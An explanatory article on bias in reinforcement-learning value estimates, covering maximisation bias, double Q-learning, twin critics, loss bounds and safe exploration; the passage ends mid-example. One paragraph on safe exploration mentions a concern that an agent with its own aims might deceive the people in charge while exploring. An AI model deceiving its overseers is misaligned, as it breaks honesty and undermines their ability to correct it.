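# Biased value estimates in reinforcement learning: can the optimal return still be reached, and what follows for safe exploration?

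## What does it mean for a value estimate to be biased, and for the optimal return to be recovered?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total over time, without being shown the right answer. Researchers have used it to train programs to play board games and video games and to control robots.

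The program is the learner, or agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action based on the environment's current state, then receives a reward (a single number, possibly negative) as the environment moves to a new state. For a cleaning robot, the state might be its position and battery charge. Its actions might be to drive, vacuum or head for the charger, and its reward might be one point for each patch of dirt removed and minus twenty for a flat battery. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, also assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

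A reward scores a single step, while the agent aims for a high return, which is the total reward from a given point on. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, with γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives nothing now and 2 at the next step. The slower action is better when γ = 0.9, since its return is 1.8, but worse when γ = 0.4, since its return is then 0.8. An "optimal return" is therefore optimal for a particular γ. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, interprets the discount as a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that everything ends after each step. On that reading, an agent with γ = 0.9 looks about ten steps ahead.

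A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return from starting in s and following π. In the notation of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is V_π(s) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗrₜ | s₀ = s]. The value of an action in a state, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards: Q_π(s, a) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗrₜ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

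With finitely many states and actions, at least one policy does as well as any other from every state. Such a policy is called optimal, and its values are written V\* and Q\*. An agent that had Q\* could act optimally without planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, because Q\* already accounts for later rewards. In practice the agent has only estimates of these values, in a table or a neural network, and revises them as it receives rewards. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. It is optimal if the estimates are exact, and may still be optimal if they are not.

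### Bias and random error

Imagine training the same learner from scratch a thousand times in the same environment, with different luck each time. Its estimate for a given action will vary from run to run, and that variation is random error. Bias is the distance between the average of those estimates and the true value:

bias = E[Q̂(s, a)] − Q(s, a),

where Q̂ is the estimate. A positive bias is overestimation and a negative bias underestimation. The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, so either part alone can make an estimate bad. Kitchen scales that jump about by 50 grams show random error, and weighing the flour ten times and averaging will mostly remove it. Scales that always read 200 grams too high are biased, and no amount of reweighing on them helps.

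One estimate above the truth is therefore no proof of bias. The literature does not always make this distinction clear. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) say that Q overestimates an action when Q(s, a) > q_π(s, a), a definition that applies to a single estimate regardless of the average over many runs. But they, like most people who write about the subject, are concerned with systematic overestimation, which is bias in the statistical sense.

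The true value in their definition is the value of a particular policy π. For Q-learning, a widely used method, they take π to be the greedy policy of the current estimates, not the optimal policy. An estimate can therefore be unbiased by their definition and still be wrong about the optimal policy. Suppose someone always drives home by a slow road and knows exactly how long it takes. The best route would take less time. If a shorter drive has a higher value, the driver's estimate is unbiased for their own policy but too low for the optimal one.

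Bias is easier to measure against the agent's own policy, because an experimenter can run that policy and observe its return. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, using programs that had learned to play Atari video games. They averaged the programs' value estimates over long evaluation runs and compared the averages with the discounted returns that the learned policies went on to collect. Without bias, the two figures would have matched. Bias can arise in several ways, including taking the highest of several noisy estimates and computing one estimate from another that is already wrong.

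Stuart Armstrong uses "biased" differently in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. There, the agent is learning which reward function it ought to maximise, and the learning process is biased if the agent's own policy can influence the expected answer. An agent could have exact value estimates for every reward function and still be biased in this sense.

### Which errors change behaviour

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, A and B, with true values of 1 and 0. The table shows what a greedy agent does with three sets of value estimates.

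| Estimates | A | B | Greedy choice | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 5 added to both | 6 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 1.1 added to B only | 1 | 1.1 | B | 0 |

The greedy policy uses only the ranking of the estimates, so what matters is the difference between their errors. B overtakes A when its error exceeds A's by more than 1, which is the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the second best. Adding 5 to every estimate therefore leaves behaviour optimal, but overestimating B alone by 1.1 loses the whole return. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue more generally that if all values were uniformly too high, the agent's preferences among actions would be preserved, and we would not expect a worse policy.

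With more than one state, a uniform bias must be equal across states as well as actions, which is a strong requirement. Suppose the extra 5 applies to both actions in one room of a building and nowhere else. The agent still chooses correctly inside that room. In the corridor outside, though, the actions that lead to the room look better than they are, because the agent computes their values partly from the room's inflated ones. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, errors in practice do differ between states and actions, and learners that build estimates on other estimates pass on wrong information about which states are worth reaching.

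Fox, in a chapter written with Ari Pakman and Naftali Tishby, compares the gap between two actions' values with the noise in the estimates. If the gap is much larger than the noise, the worse action looks worse with high probability. If the gap is tiny, the agent may well confuse the two actions, but it loses almost no return by doing so. Confusion does the most harm when the gap and the noise are of similar size. Fox also warns that when bias spreads from state to state, even an action that is far from optimal can look best because it leads into a region full of inflated estimates.

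### Three things "recovering the optimal return" can mean

People who ask whether a biased learner can still reach the optimal return may have any of three things in mind.

Recovering the optimal return can mean three things. The first is that, once learning is over, the agent's policy earns as much as the optimal policy would. The second is that the agent has an accurate estimate of what the optimal policy would earn. The third is that the agent keeps its regret low, where regret is the return lost during learning compared with following the optimal policy from the start. A company that trains a robot in a simulator cares mostly about how the robot acts in the end, because simulated crashes do no damage. A hospital that compares treatments on real patients has to care about what it loses while it learns.

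The agent with 5 added to both estimates acts perfectly but overestimates the optimal return by a factor of six. It is also possible to know the optimal return without knowing how to achieve it. Someone who is told that one of two boxes holds a prize worth 1 and the other is empty knows the optimal return, but not which box to open.

*Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (2019) studies problems in which the agent sees a situation, picks an action and gets a reward, but its choice doesn't affect the next situation. In certain cases where rewards depend linearly on features of the situation, accurately estimating the optimal value takes far fewer samples than finding a policy that earns close to it. Such an estimate could help someone decide whether a learning system is worth the effort, since even the best available policy may be mediocre. This reduction in samples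 depends on structure that lets one observation inform others. With a handful of unrelated actions, estimating the best value takes about as much data as finding a nearly best action.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Lee, Kong and colleagues proved in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) that the general problem is hard. Under stronger assumptions, they found a method that needs a number of samples growing roughly with the square root of d, the number of dimensions. They also give a more practical algorithm that estimates an upper bound on the optimal value.

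Acting well in the end and losing little while learning conflict more directly. The clearest example is the plain bandit problem, in which a learner plays slot machines with unknown average payouts for n rounds and then chooses one machine. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that a tighter limit on regret during play increases the smallest achievable shortfall of the final choice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the relation as rₙ ≥ exp(−C·Rₙ), where rₙ is the expected shortfall of the final choice, Rₙ is the regret over the n rounds and C is a positive constant.

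The inequality implies that if a learner's regret grows only logarithmically with n, its final shortfall can shrink no faster than polynomially. A learner that plays every machine equally often has high regret in every round, but its final shortfall shrinks exponentially with n. This gives it the advantage in long experiments, but for small and moderate n, *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* finds that strategies designed to keep regret low can also make the better final choice.

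*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) describes an extreme case where the learner may pick the situations it practises on. It can keep its regret low by picking the same situation every time and learning one good action for it, but it then has very little information about what to do in any other situation.

### Exploration, traps and reversible environments

Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn what they bring. Without it, an agent may never find out that another action is better. This can happen with the two actions above if the error is an underestimate. If A is estimated at −0.1 and B at 0, a greedy agent takes B, receives the 0 it predicted, and has no reason to try A. A common remedy is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Another is optimism, which means acting as if uncertain actions were as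 good as the evidence allows. This optimism differs from overestimation because, as van Hasselt and colleagues stress, an exploration bonus goes to actions whose values are still uncertain, whereas the overestimates they study appear after the learner has updated on its experience, when the values look settled.

Safe exploration means learning about an environment while keeping the harm done during learning within a limit. For example, a driver learning how a car handles on snow starts in a wide, empty space. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes novice pilots of remote-controlled helicopters, who lift the helicopter barely off the ground and land it immediately, and for a while stay low enough that switching off the engine would do no damage. Under the paper's formal definition, whenever someone calls the agent back, its probability of being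 able to return to its starting state, calculated from what it has learned so far, must be at least a chosen value.

Some researchers use "safe exploration" to mean that an agent's reasons for exploring stay harmless. They worry that an agent that has acquired its own aims might choose experiments to serve those aims, perhaps by deceiving the people in charge. In what follows, the term refers only to avoiding accidents, since an agent with harmless motives can still cause one while exploring, such as by driving off a cliff.

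A trap is a state from which the agent can never get back to a good return. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a skier who avoids skiing down into a valley with no lift back up. The run down may still be excellent. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, so that taking A forever gives a return of 10. If B gives 0 once and then lets the agent carry on as before, trying B reduces the return by 1. If B gives 0 and leads to a state where every reward is 0 forever, trying it loses all 10, and the agent can't use its now accurate estimate of B. An agent in a trap may even be following the optimal policy for its current state, since every policy there gives a return of 0. Acting well in the end therefore has to mean getting the return that the optimal policy would have gotten from the start, without the agent's mistakes.

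A reversible, or ergodic, environment is one in which every state can be reached again from every other, so no mistake is permanent. For example, a walker exploring a town can take any number of wrong turnings and still get back to the station. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practical problems. It holds more often in training than in use, because a simulator or a video game can be restarted after every disaster but a crashed helicopter cannot. Reversibility requires only that some policy leads back, and the agent may not have found that policy yet. Recovery can also be slow, as when a broken leg takes months to heal.

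## Can the return of the best policy be estimated without bias?

Averaging the results of many runs of a single policy gives an unbiased estimate of its return. Estimating the return of the best policy is harder because nobody knows in advance which policy is best. Estimating the return of every candidate and reporting the highest estimate gives a figure that is too high on average, even when each estimate is unbiased.

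### Why the highest estimate is too high

If a hundred people each toss a fair coin ten times, the best result will usually be eight or nine heads, but whoever got it should expect only five from the next ten tosses. Similarly, the highest of several noisy value estimates is too high on average, because an estimate can rank first through lucky noise as well as through a high true value. This error is called maximisation bias in reinforcement learning. Economists know it from auctions as the winner's curse, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. When the estimates are of harm, the lowest is too low on average.

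Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves this for any number M of options with true means μ₁, …, μ_M and unbiased estimates μ̂₁, …, μ̂_M. If μ\* is the highest true mean, then

E[maxᵢ μ̂ᵢ] ≥ μ\*,

with equality if and only if every option that is truly best is certain to have the highest estimate, alone or in a tie. To see why, take one of the truly best options. Its estimate averages μ\*. Whenever that estimate is the highest, the maximum equals it, and whenever another estimate is higher, the maximum exceeds it. So the maximum is never below a number that averages μ\*, and any chance of exceeding that number pushes the average up.

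Equality is rare in practice because it requires noise too small to ever change which option ranks first. If two options are equally good and their estimates vary independently, each estimate will sometimes exceed the other, so the bias is positive.

There is also a limit on how large the bias can get. Van Hasselt takes it from a 1985 result by Aven:

bias ≤ √( (M − 1)/M · Σᵢ Var(μ̂ᵢ) ).

The bound depends only on the variances of the estimates, so it holds whatever the true means are. It shrinks as more data reduce the variances. If all the estimates have the same variance v, the bound is √((M − 1)v), which grows with the number of options. When the noise is normally distributed, the bias is well below the bound. For example, with 20 equally good options and estimates of variance 1, the bias is 1.87 and the bound is 4.36.

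The bias can still be large. Van Hasselt simulated a website with 1,000 advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50% and shown to 100 visitors. The highest observed rate overestimated the true maximum by more than 15 percentage points.

### Why no estimator is unbiased in every case

The learner can't simply calculate the overestimate and subtract it, because its size depends on the gaps between the true means, which the learner doesn't know. Van Hasselt credits Blumenthal and Cohen (1968), in *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means*, with showing that no unbiased estimator of the larger mean exists for two normal distributions. In 1985, Dhariyal and colleagues extended the result to any number of options and to many other distributions. "Unbiased" here means unbiased for every possible set of true means, though an estimator can easily be unbiased for one particular set.

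If the second mean is fixed at 0 and the first rises from −1 to 1, the larger of the two stays at 0 until the first mean reaches 0, then rises one for one with it, so its graph has a sharp corner. The average output of any estimator changes smoothly with the first mean, because a small change in the mean shifts the normal distribution of the data only slightly. This is true even of the rule "take the higher sample average", which has a corner of its own, because averaging over the noise rounds it off. A smooth curve must differ somewhere from a graph with a corner, so every estimator is biased for some values of the means. For the higher sample average, the bias is largest at the corner, where the two options are equally good.

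More data reduces the bias. For two equally good options with unit-variance normal noise and n samples of each, the higher sample mean overestimates the true value by 1/√(πn) on average. That is 0.40 for 2 samples, 0.04 for 200 and 0.004 for 20,000. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow, and van Hasselt proves that the highest estimate is consistent whenever the individual estimates are. The non-existence theorem therefore does not rule out learning the optimal value to any desired accuracy, given enough data on every option.

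Even in large samples, though, the bias can remain significant relative to the random error. In the example, the bias and the random error of each average both shrink like 1/√n, so the bias stays at about 56% of the random error however large n becomes. More generally, Hirano and Porter prove in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals* that no sequence of estimators is even locally asymptotically unbiased where the target has a kink. Roughly, the bias near the kink does not become negligible compared with the noise.

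Prior knowledge helps only if it is right. Van Hasselt considers two fair coins, each tossed twice, and a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over each coin's probability of heads. The Bayesian's estimate of the better coin's probability of heads averages 0.66, although the true probability is 0.5 for both. Much of this overestimate comes from the prior, which implies an expected value of two thirds for the better coin before any toss. The estimate is correct on average over all the pairs of coins that the prior describes, but it is too high on average for this pair.

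### Choosing with one half of the data and valuing with the other

The highest estimate is biased upwards because the same noise affects both which option is chosen and the value reported for it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed a double estimator, which splits the samples at random into two halves, uses the first half to choose the option that looks best, and reports that option's average in the second half. Luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so this average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value.

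The chosen option may not be the best one, however. The double estimator's average is

Σᵢ P(option i is chosen) · μᵢ,

a weighted average of the true means, which cannot exceed the highest of them. It falls short whenever there is any chance of choosing a worse option. If all the options are equally good, no choice is wrong and the bias is zero.

If the learner samples each of the two earlier actions, A worth 1 and B worth 0, twice with normal noise of variance 1, each average has variance ½. The difference between the two averages then has mean 1 and variance 1, so B has the higher average about 16% of the time. The expected value of the higher average is Φ(1) + φ(1) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083, where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. This is about 0.08 above A's true value of 1.

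The double estimator chooses between the actions using only one sample of each, so the difference between the samples has variance 2. It chooses A with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Its expected value is 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.76, which is too low by 0.24. The same calculation for other gaps gives the following biases.

| True gap between A and B | Bias of the higher average | Bias of the double estimator |
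|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.24 |
| 3 | +0.0004 | −0.05 |

With this much noise, a gap of 1 is close to the worst case for the double estimator. If the gap is much smaller, a wrong choice lowers the estimate only slightly, and if it is much larger, wrong choices are rare. The double estimator also uses only half the data at each stage, which adds to its error. At a gap of 1, its average squared error is 1.24, compared with 0.42 for the higher average. Swapping the two halves and averaging both results reduces the error to 0.86, still about twice that of the higher average.

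So splitting the data does not always reduce the bias, and van Hasselt proves that in some cases every version of it has a larger bias than taking the maximum. In a more realistic version of his advertising simulation, with click rates spread between 2% and 5%, taking the maximum was the most accurate of the methods he compared when there were 30 advertisements and the least accurate when there were 3,000. With more advertisements, each had fewer visitors and the gaps between click rates were smaller.

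The double estimator does have a known direction of error. Suppose a company wants to know whether its best new policy beats the one it already uses. A high estimate from the maximum may be due to luck. The double estimator can also give too high an estimate in a single experiment, but it does not overestimate on average, so a win over the old policy is better evidence of a real improvement.

### How Q-learning passes the error from state to state

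So far the options have been separate, like slot machines. In an environment with many states the learner also computes its estimates from one another, a practice called bootstrapping. Q-learning does this after every step. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The target contains the highest of several noisy estimates for the next state, so it is too high on average. This error becomes part of Q(s, a). When the agent later reaches s from another state, the error enters that state's estimates too.

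Suppose a corridor ends in a room with ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and the highest of the ten estimates is 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and no rewards on the way, the action that leads into the room is estimated at 0.45, and the action before that at 0.405. Discounting shrinks the inherited error at each step, but states along the way with several noisy actions add errors of their own. If the maximum at every state adds the same excess b, the overestimate of an action settles at γb/(1 − γ). This is 9b for γ = 0.9 and 19b for γ = 0.95, so even a small bias per step can become large as γ approaches 1.

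*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) demonstrates this by adding zero-mean noise to the Q-values inside the target. Q-learning's estimates then settled above the optimal values.

Van Hasselt's best-known illustration is roulette. His simulated player could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or leave the table for a payoff of $0. Each bet led back to the same table, so every overestimate fed into the next round of estimates. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets ranged from $22.63 to $22.67. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, they ranged from $9.58 to $9.64, still high enough that a greedy player would never stop betting.

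Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to this update. The learner keeps two tables, Qᴬ and Qᴮ, and at each step picks one at random to update. If it picks Qᴬ, it uses Qᴬ to choose the best-looking next action a\*, and Qᴮ to value it:

Qᴬ(s, a) ← Qᴬ(s, a) + α [ r + γ Qᴮ(s′, a\*) − Qᴬ(s, a) ].

The update for Qᴮ swaps the roles. Each experience updates only one table, so the errors in the two tables stay largely separate. At roulette, Double Q-learning approached the true values far sooner than Q-learning, without much underestimation. Van Hasselt proved that, like Q-learning, it converges to the optimal values in the limit under certain conditions, including that the learner stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

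His second experiment shows that an agent can act better without estimating the optimal return much more accurately. The agent had to cross a grid of nine squares. Each step before the goal brought −12 or +10 with equal probability, and the goal brought +5, so the shortest route was best and had a discounted value of about 0.36. Double Q-learning earned much more per step than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting square's value was hardly closer to 0.36. Its errors distorted the ranking of the actions less.

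Sutton and Barto's textbook has a smaller example. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, all of which end the episode with a random reward that averages −0.1 and has a variance of 1, so going left is a mistake. If there are 20 such actions and the agent has tried each once, the highest reward will be about 1.8 on average, which makes going left look much better than going right. If the agent averaged the rewards for each action, it would need to try each one about 350 times before the expected value of the highest average dropped to zero.

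Xue, Kudenko and Khosla (2026), in *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning*, reran this example with 20 actions. Q-learning at first went left much more often than right, while Double Q-learning soon corrected itself. With 100 actions, Q-learning did considerably worse. When the researchers replaced the random rewards with a fixed −0.1, Q-learning stopped overestimating. The overestimation came back when they then added random noise to the stored values after each episode. Noise from the learning process is therefore enough to cause overestimation even when the environment isn't random, and neural networks produce plenty of this noise.

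Xue and colleagues favour QV-learning, which has no maximum in its updates. It learns a value V(s) for each state from the rewards that actually follow, and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for the Q-values. This avoided the overestimation in the example. But V reflects all the agent's actions, including exploratory ones, so while the agent is still exploring, V can be lower than the best policy's return. The paper's proof that the Q-values become optimal also assumes that V eventually matches the Q-value of the action the agent takes, which they support with experiments rather than a proof.

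### Twin critics and ensembles

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, in which an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari games, computes its targets with an older copy of its own network so that the targets don't move with every update. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver's Double DQN uses the current network to select the next action and the older copy to estimate that action's value. This required little change, since DQN already had both networks. But because one network is an older copy of the other, both are likely to overestimate the same actions.

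A robot's motor can apply any force within a range, so an algorithm can't find the maximum value by checking every action. Actor-critic methods instead use one network, the actor, to propose an action and another, the critic, to estimate its value. Training the actor to propose actions that the critic rates highly has much the same effect as taking a maximum. According to *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025), the actor's policy then overexploits regions where the critic's predictions are too high.

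The usual remedy since 2018 has been to train two critics and believe the lower one:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this rule, clipped double Q-learning, in an algorithm called TD3, and the widely used Soft Actor-Critic also uses it. If two critics make independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1 about the same action, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 on average. This counteracts the actor's tendency to choose overrated actions, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result deliberately pessimistic and describes underestimation as usually less dangerous than overestimation, because underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation draws the actor towards actions whose value is not actually high.

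Other methods use more than two estimates. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists several: Averaged-DQN averages over past networks to reduce the variance, Maxmin DQN takes the minimum over an ensemble, and REDQ uses random subsets of a larger ensemble. In TQC, the critics predict a distribution of possible returns, and the largest values are discarded before the target is computed. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) also discards the largest values and reports that performance became substantially worse without this step.

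Some researchers have proposed compromises between the maximum and the double estimator. *Estimating Maximum Expected Value through Gaussian Approximation* (2016) weights each option's average by the estimated probability that it is the highest. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) takes the option with the highest average, tests whether each other option is significantly worse, and averages it with those that are not. A significance level of 0.5 gives the plain maximum. Smaller significance levels include more options in the average, which tends to lower the estimate. In the example with A worth 1 and B worth 0, a test so strict that it never excluded either option would give 0.5 on average.

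A setting like this can remove the bias in a given problem, but by the non-existence theorem, no setting and no rule that picks the setting from the data can remove it in every problem. Waltz and Okhrin also describe a version that adjusts the significance level during training by comparing the estimates with the return of the current greedy policy, which may not be optimal.

### How much bias remains

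Nagarajan and colleagues tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it overestimated values in every one except Montezuma's Revenge. Their own method, Deep Double Q-learning, is closer to the original 2010 algorithm. It trains two sets of Q-values on separate batches of experience, and each set helps compute the other's targets. Overestimation fell in 42 of the 57 games but did not disappear, partly because the two sets share most of one network. When the researchers gave each set its own network, the estimates were often too low instead.

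Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested how the number of actions affects tabular Q-learning and Double Q-learning, using a single state with 20 to 80 actions whose rewards all averaged 0. After 10,000 steps, Q-learning's highest value was above 0 and Double Q-learning's was below it, and both errors grew with the number of actions. The double estimator is unbiased when all options are equally good and the samples are independent. Double Q-learning presumably underestimates here because its samples aren't independent, since each table's updates use the other's values and the agent mostly samples the actions it currently prefers.

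Li and colleagues propose using one table to shortlist the K actions with the highest estimated values, and the other to choose the best of those and estimate its value. With K = 1 this is Double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions the bias is positive, as in Q-learning. The bias may vanish for some K in between, but the right K differs from problem to problem.

For twin critics, recent evidence points to moderate underestimation. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) studies agents that choose a discrete mode and a continuous movement together, and finds that the clipped update produces a small, stable underestimate. When the experimenters randomised the simulated environment during training, bias grew substantially in methods based on Soft Actor-Critic without the clipped update, but stayed within narrow limits in the TD3-based methods. To correct for bias, *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026)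 lowers the target by an amount that depends on how uncertain noise makes it.

Reducing bias does not always improve play. Across the 57 games, Deep Double Q-learning scored 31% higher than Double DQN, measured by the average of the middle half of the scores relative to human players. The version with two separate networks overestimated far less but scored only 23% higher than Double DQN. On a subset of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each of the two networks its own store of experience. The estimates fell again, but the agents played substantially worse.

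## How much return is lost by acting on biased estimates?

An agent with wrong value estimates may still choose the right action in every state, or it may repeat the same small mistake for as long as it runs. Its worst possible loss depends on the largest error in its estimates and the discount factor γ. Singh and Yee derived this limit in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), slightly improving a result in a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas. At the time, researchers were starting to replace tables of values with approximations such as neural networks, and they did not know whether a small approximation error could make an agent behave arbitrarily badly.

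### The worst case

Suppose every estimated Q-value is within ε of the optimal one, so that |Q̂(s, a) − Q\*(s, a)| ≤ ε for every state and action. Let π̂ be the greedy policy for these estimates. Then, from every state s,

V\*(s) − V_π̂(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

To prove this, let z be the state where the greedy policy loses the most, and let L be that loss. Let a be an optimal action in z and b the action the agent takes.

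1. The agent takes b, so Q̂(z, b) ≥ Q̂(z, a). The estimate for b is at most ε too high and the estimate for a at most ε too low. Hence Q\*(z, a) − Q\*(z, b) ≤ 2ε. If the agent acted optimally from then on, it would lose at most 2ε.
2. The agent may go on making mistakes in the states that follow. From any of them it loses at most L, because L is the largest loss anywhere. That loss starts one step later, so it adds at most γL.
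3. Together these give L ≤ 2ε + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The agent does no worse than if it lost 2ε at every step, since 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ = 1/(1 − γ).

Some agents estimate only the values of states. To choose an action, they add each action's expected reward to the discounted estimate for the next state, so they must know the rewards and transition probabilities. If every estimate is within ε of V\*, the lost return is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The extra γ appears because the errors affect only the next state's value, which the agent discounts. Step 1 then gives 2γε, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

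An agent can lose the full 2ε/(1 − γ). Suppose there is one state, in which action A gives a reward of 2ε at every step and action B gives none. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, always taking A gives a return of 0.2/0.01 = 20. The optimal Q-value of B is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, because Q\* is the return from taking B once and A from then on. If the agent underestimates A by 0.1 and overestimates B by 0.1, both estimates are 19.9. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of B takes B forever and gets no reward. It loses 0.2 at each step, for a total discounted loss of 20, which is exactly 2ε/(1 − γ), although both estimates were within about half a per cent of the true values.

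The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe the limit for state values, 2γε/(1 − γ), as quite likely loose, but the loss can reach it. Suppose action A always leads to one state and action B to another, both actions are available in both states, and A gives a reward of 2γε while B gives none. The two states are then equally good. If the agent underestimates the first state by ε and overestimates the second by ε, A and B look equally good to it. An agent that always takes B loses 2γε at every step, for a total discounted loss of 2γε/(1 − γ).

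The accuracy needed for the theorem to be useful depends on the size of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the theorem's limit on the loss is informative only when ε is below 0.5. At γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, so the error must be less than half a per cent of the range of returns.

Measuring ε requires knowing the optimal values, but a programmer with a model of the environment can measure how much one more exact update would change the estimates. If it would change no state value by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), and the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)². The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) makes this bound much larger when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.001 still allows a loss of 19.8.

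Singh and Yee add that an agent can fail a task completely and still lose little discounted return. If a goal gives a reward of 1 and is 50 steps away, its value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.005, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that amount.

### Why the loss is usually smaller

To lose the full amount, an agent has to choose wrongly at every step, and each choice has to be as bad as the errors allow. The actual loss is

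V\*(s) − V_π̂(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where the average is over the states and actions that the greedy policy goes through from s. A term is zero whenever the agent takes an optimal action. Otherwise it is the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one.

If an agent's value estimates for two actions are each within ε of the truth, it can choose the worse action only if the action gap, the difference between their true values, is at most 2ε. As Farahmand points out in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, once the error in a state is below half the gap, more accurate estimates there don't change the agent's choice. If the gap is smaller than 2ε, the agent may choose the worse action, but that choice loses less than 2ε in value.

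Farahmand illustrated this with a chain of 500 states and γ = 0.95. The agent knew how the environment worked and used value iteration, which repeatedly updates all the values. After k rounds, the largest error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to γᵏ, and the average loss of the greedy policy roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). At those rates, by the time the error has fallen tenfold, the loss has fallen about seventyfold.

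The theorem behind this assumes that small gaps are rare. Suppose the proportion of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, measured over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. Errors of size ε can then mislead the agent in at most a proportion c(2ε)^ζ of those states, and each wrong choice loses at most 2ε, so the total loss is at most of order ε^(1+ζ). If ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the limit on the loss to a quarter. If nothing is known about the gaps, ζ = 0 and the limit is again proportional to ε.

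Farahmand's proof covers two actions. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, derives similar limits on the loss for any finite number of actions, in agents that learn state values and use a predictive model to score actions. The exponent can't be improved in general, since a one-step example attains it. Another of Kolomeytsev's examples shows that when the scores stay wrong, the loss can remain above a fixed positive level.

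As noted earlier, Fox, Pakman and Tishby point out in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) that random error does the most harm when it is about as large as the gap. The table below quantifies this for a single choice between two actions, where the difference between their estimates has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns add a bias of 1 in favour of the worse action.

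| True gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Average loss | Chance with bias | Average loss with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 2% | 0.07 |

With noise alone, the loss is largest at a gap of 0.75. The bias raises the loss at every gap, but the proportional increase is largest at a gap of 3, where the loss becomes about 17 times as large. This is because noise of this size would almost never cause a mistake at that gap on its own.

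### The cake example

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare et al., 2016) describes an agent with an endless supply of cake. At each step, the agent can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1, but half the time it also sends the agent permanently to a bad state. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the agent's state unchanged.

Let γ = 0.99 and let the bad state be worth −2.22. An agent that always abstains has a return of 0. Eating once and then abstaining is worth

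1 + 0.99 × (½ × 0 + ½ × (−2.22)) = −0.1.

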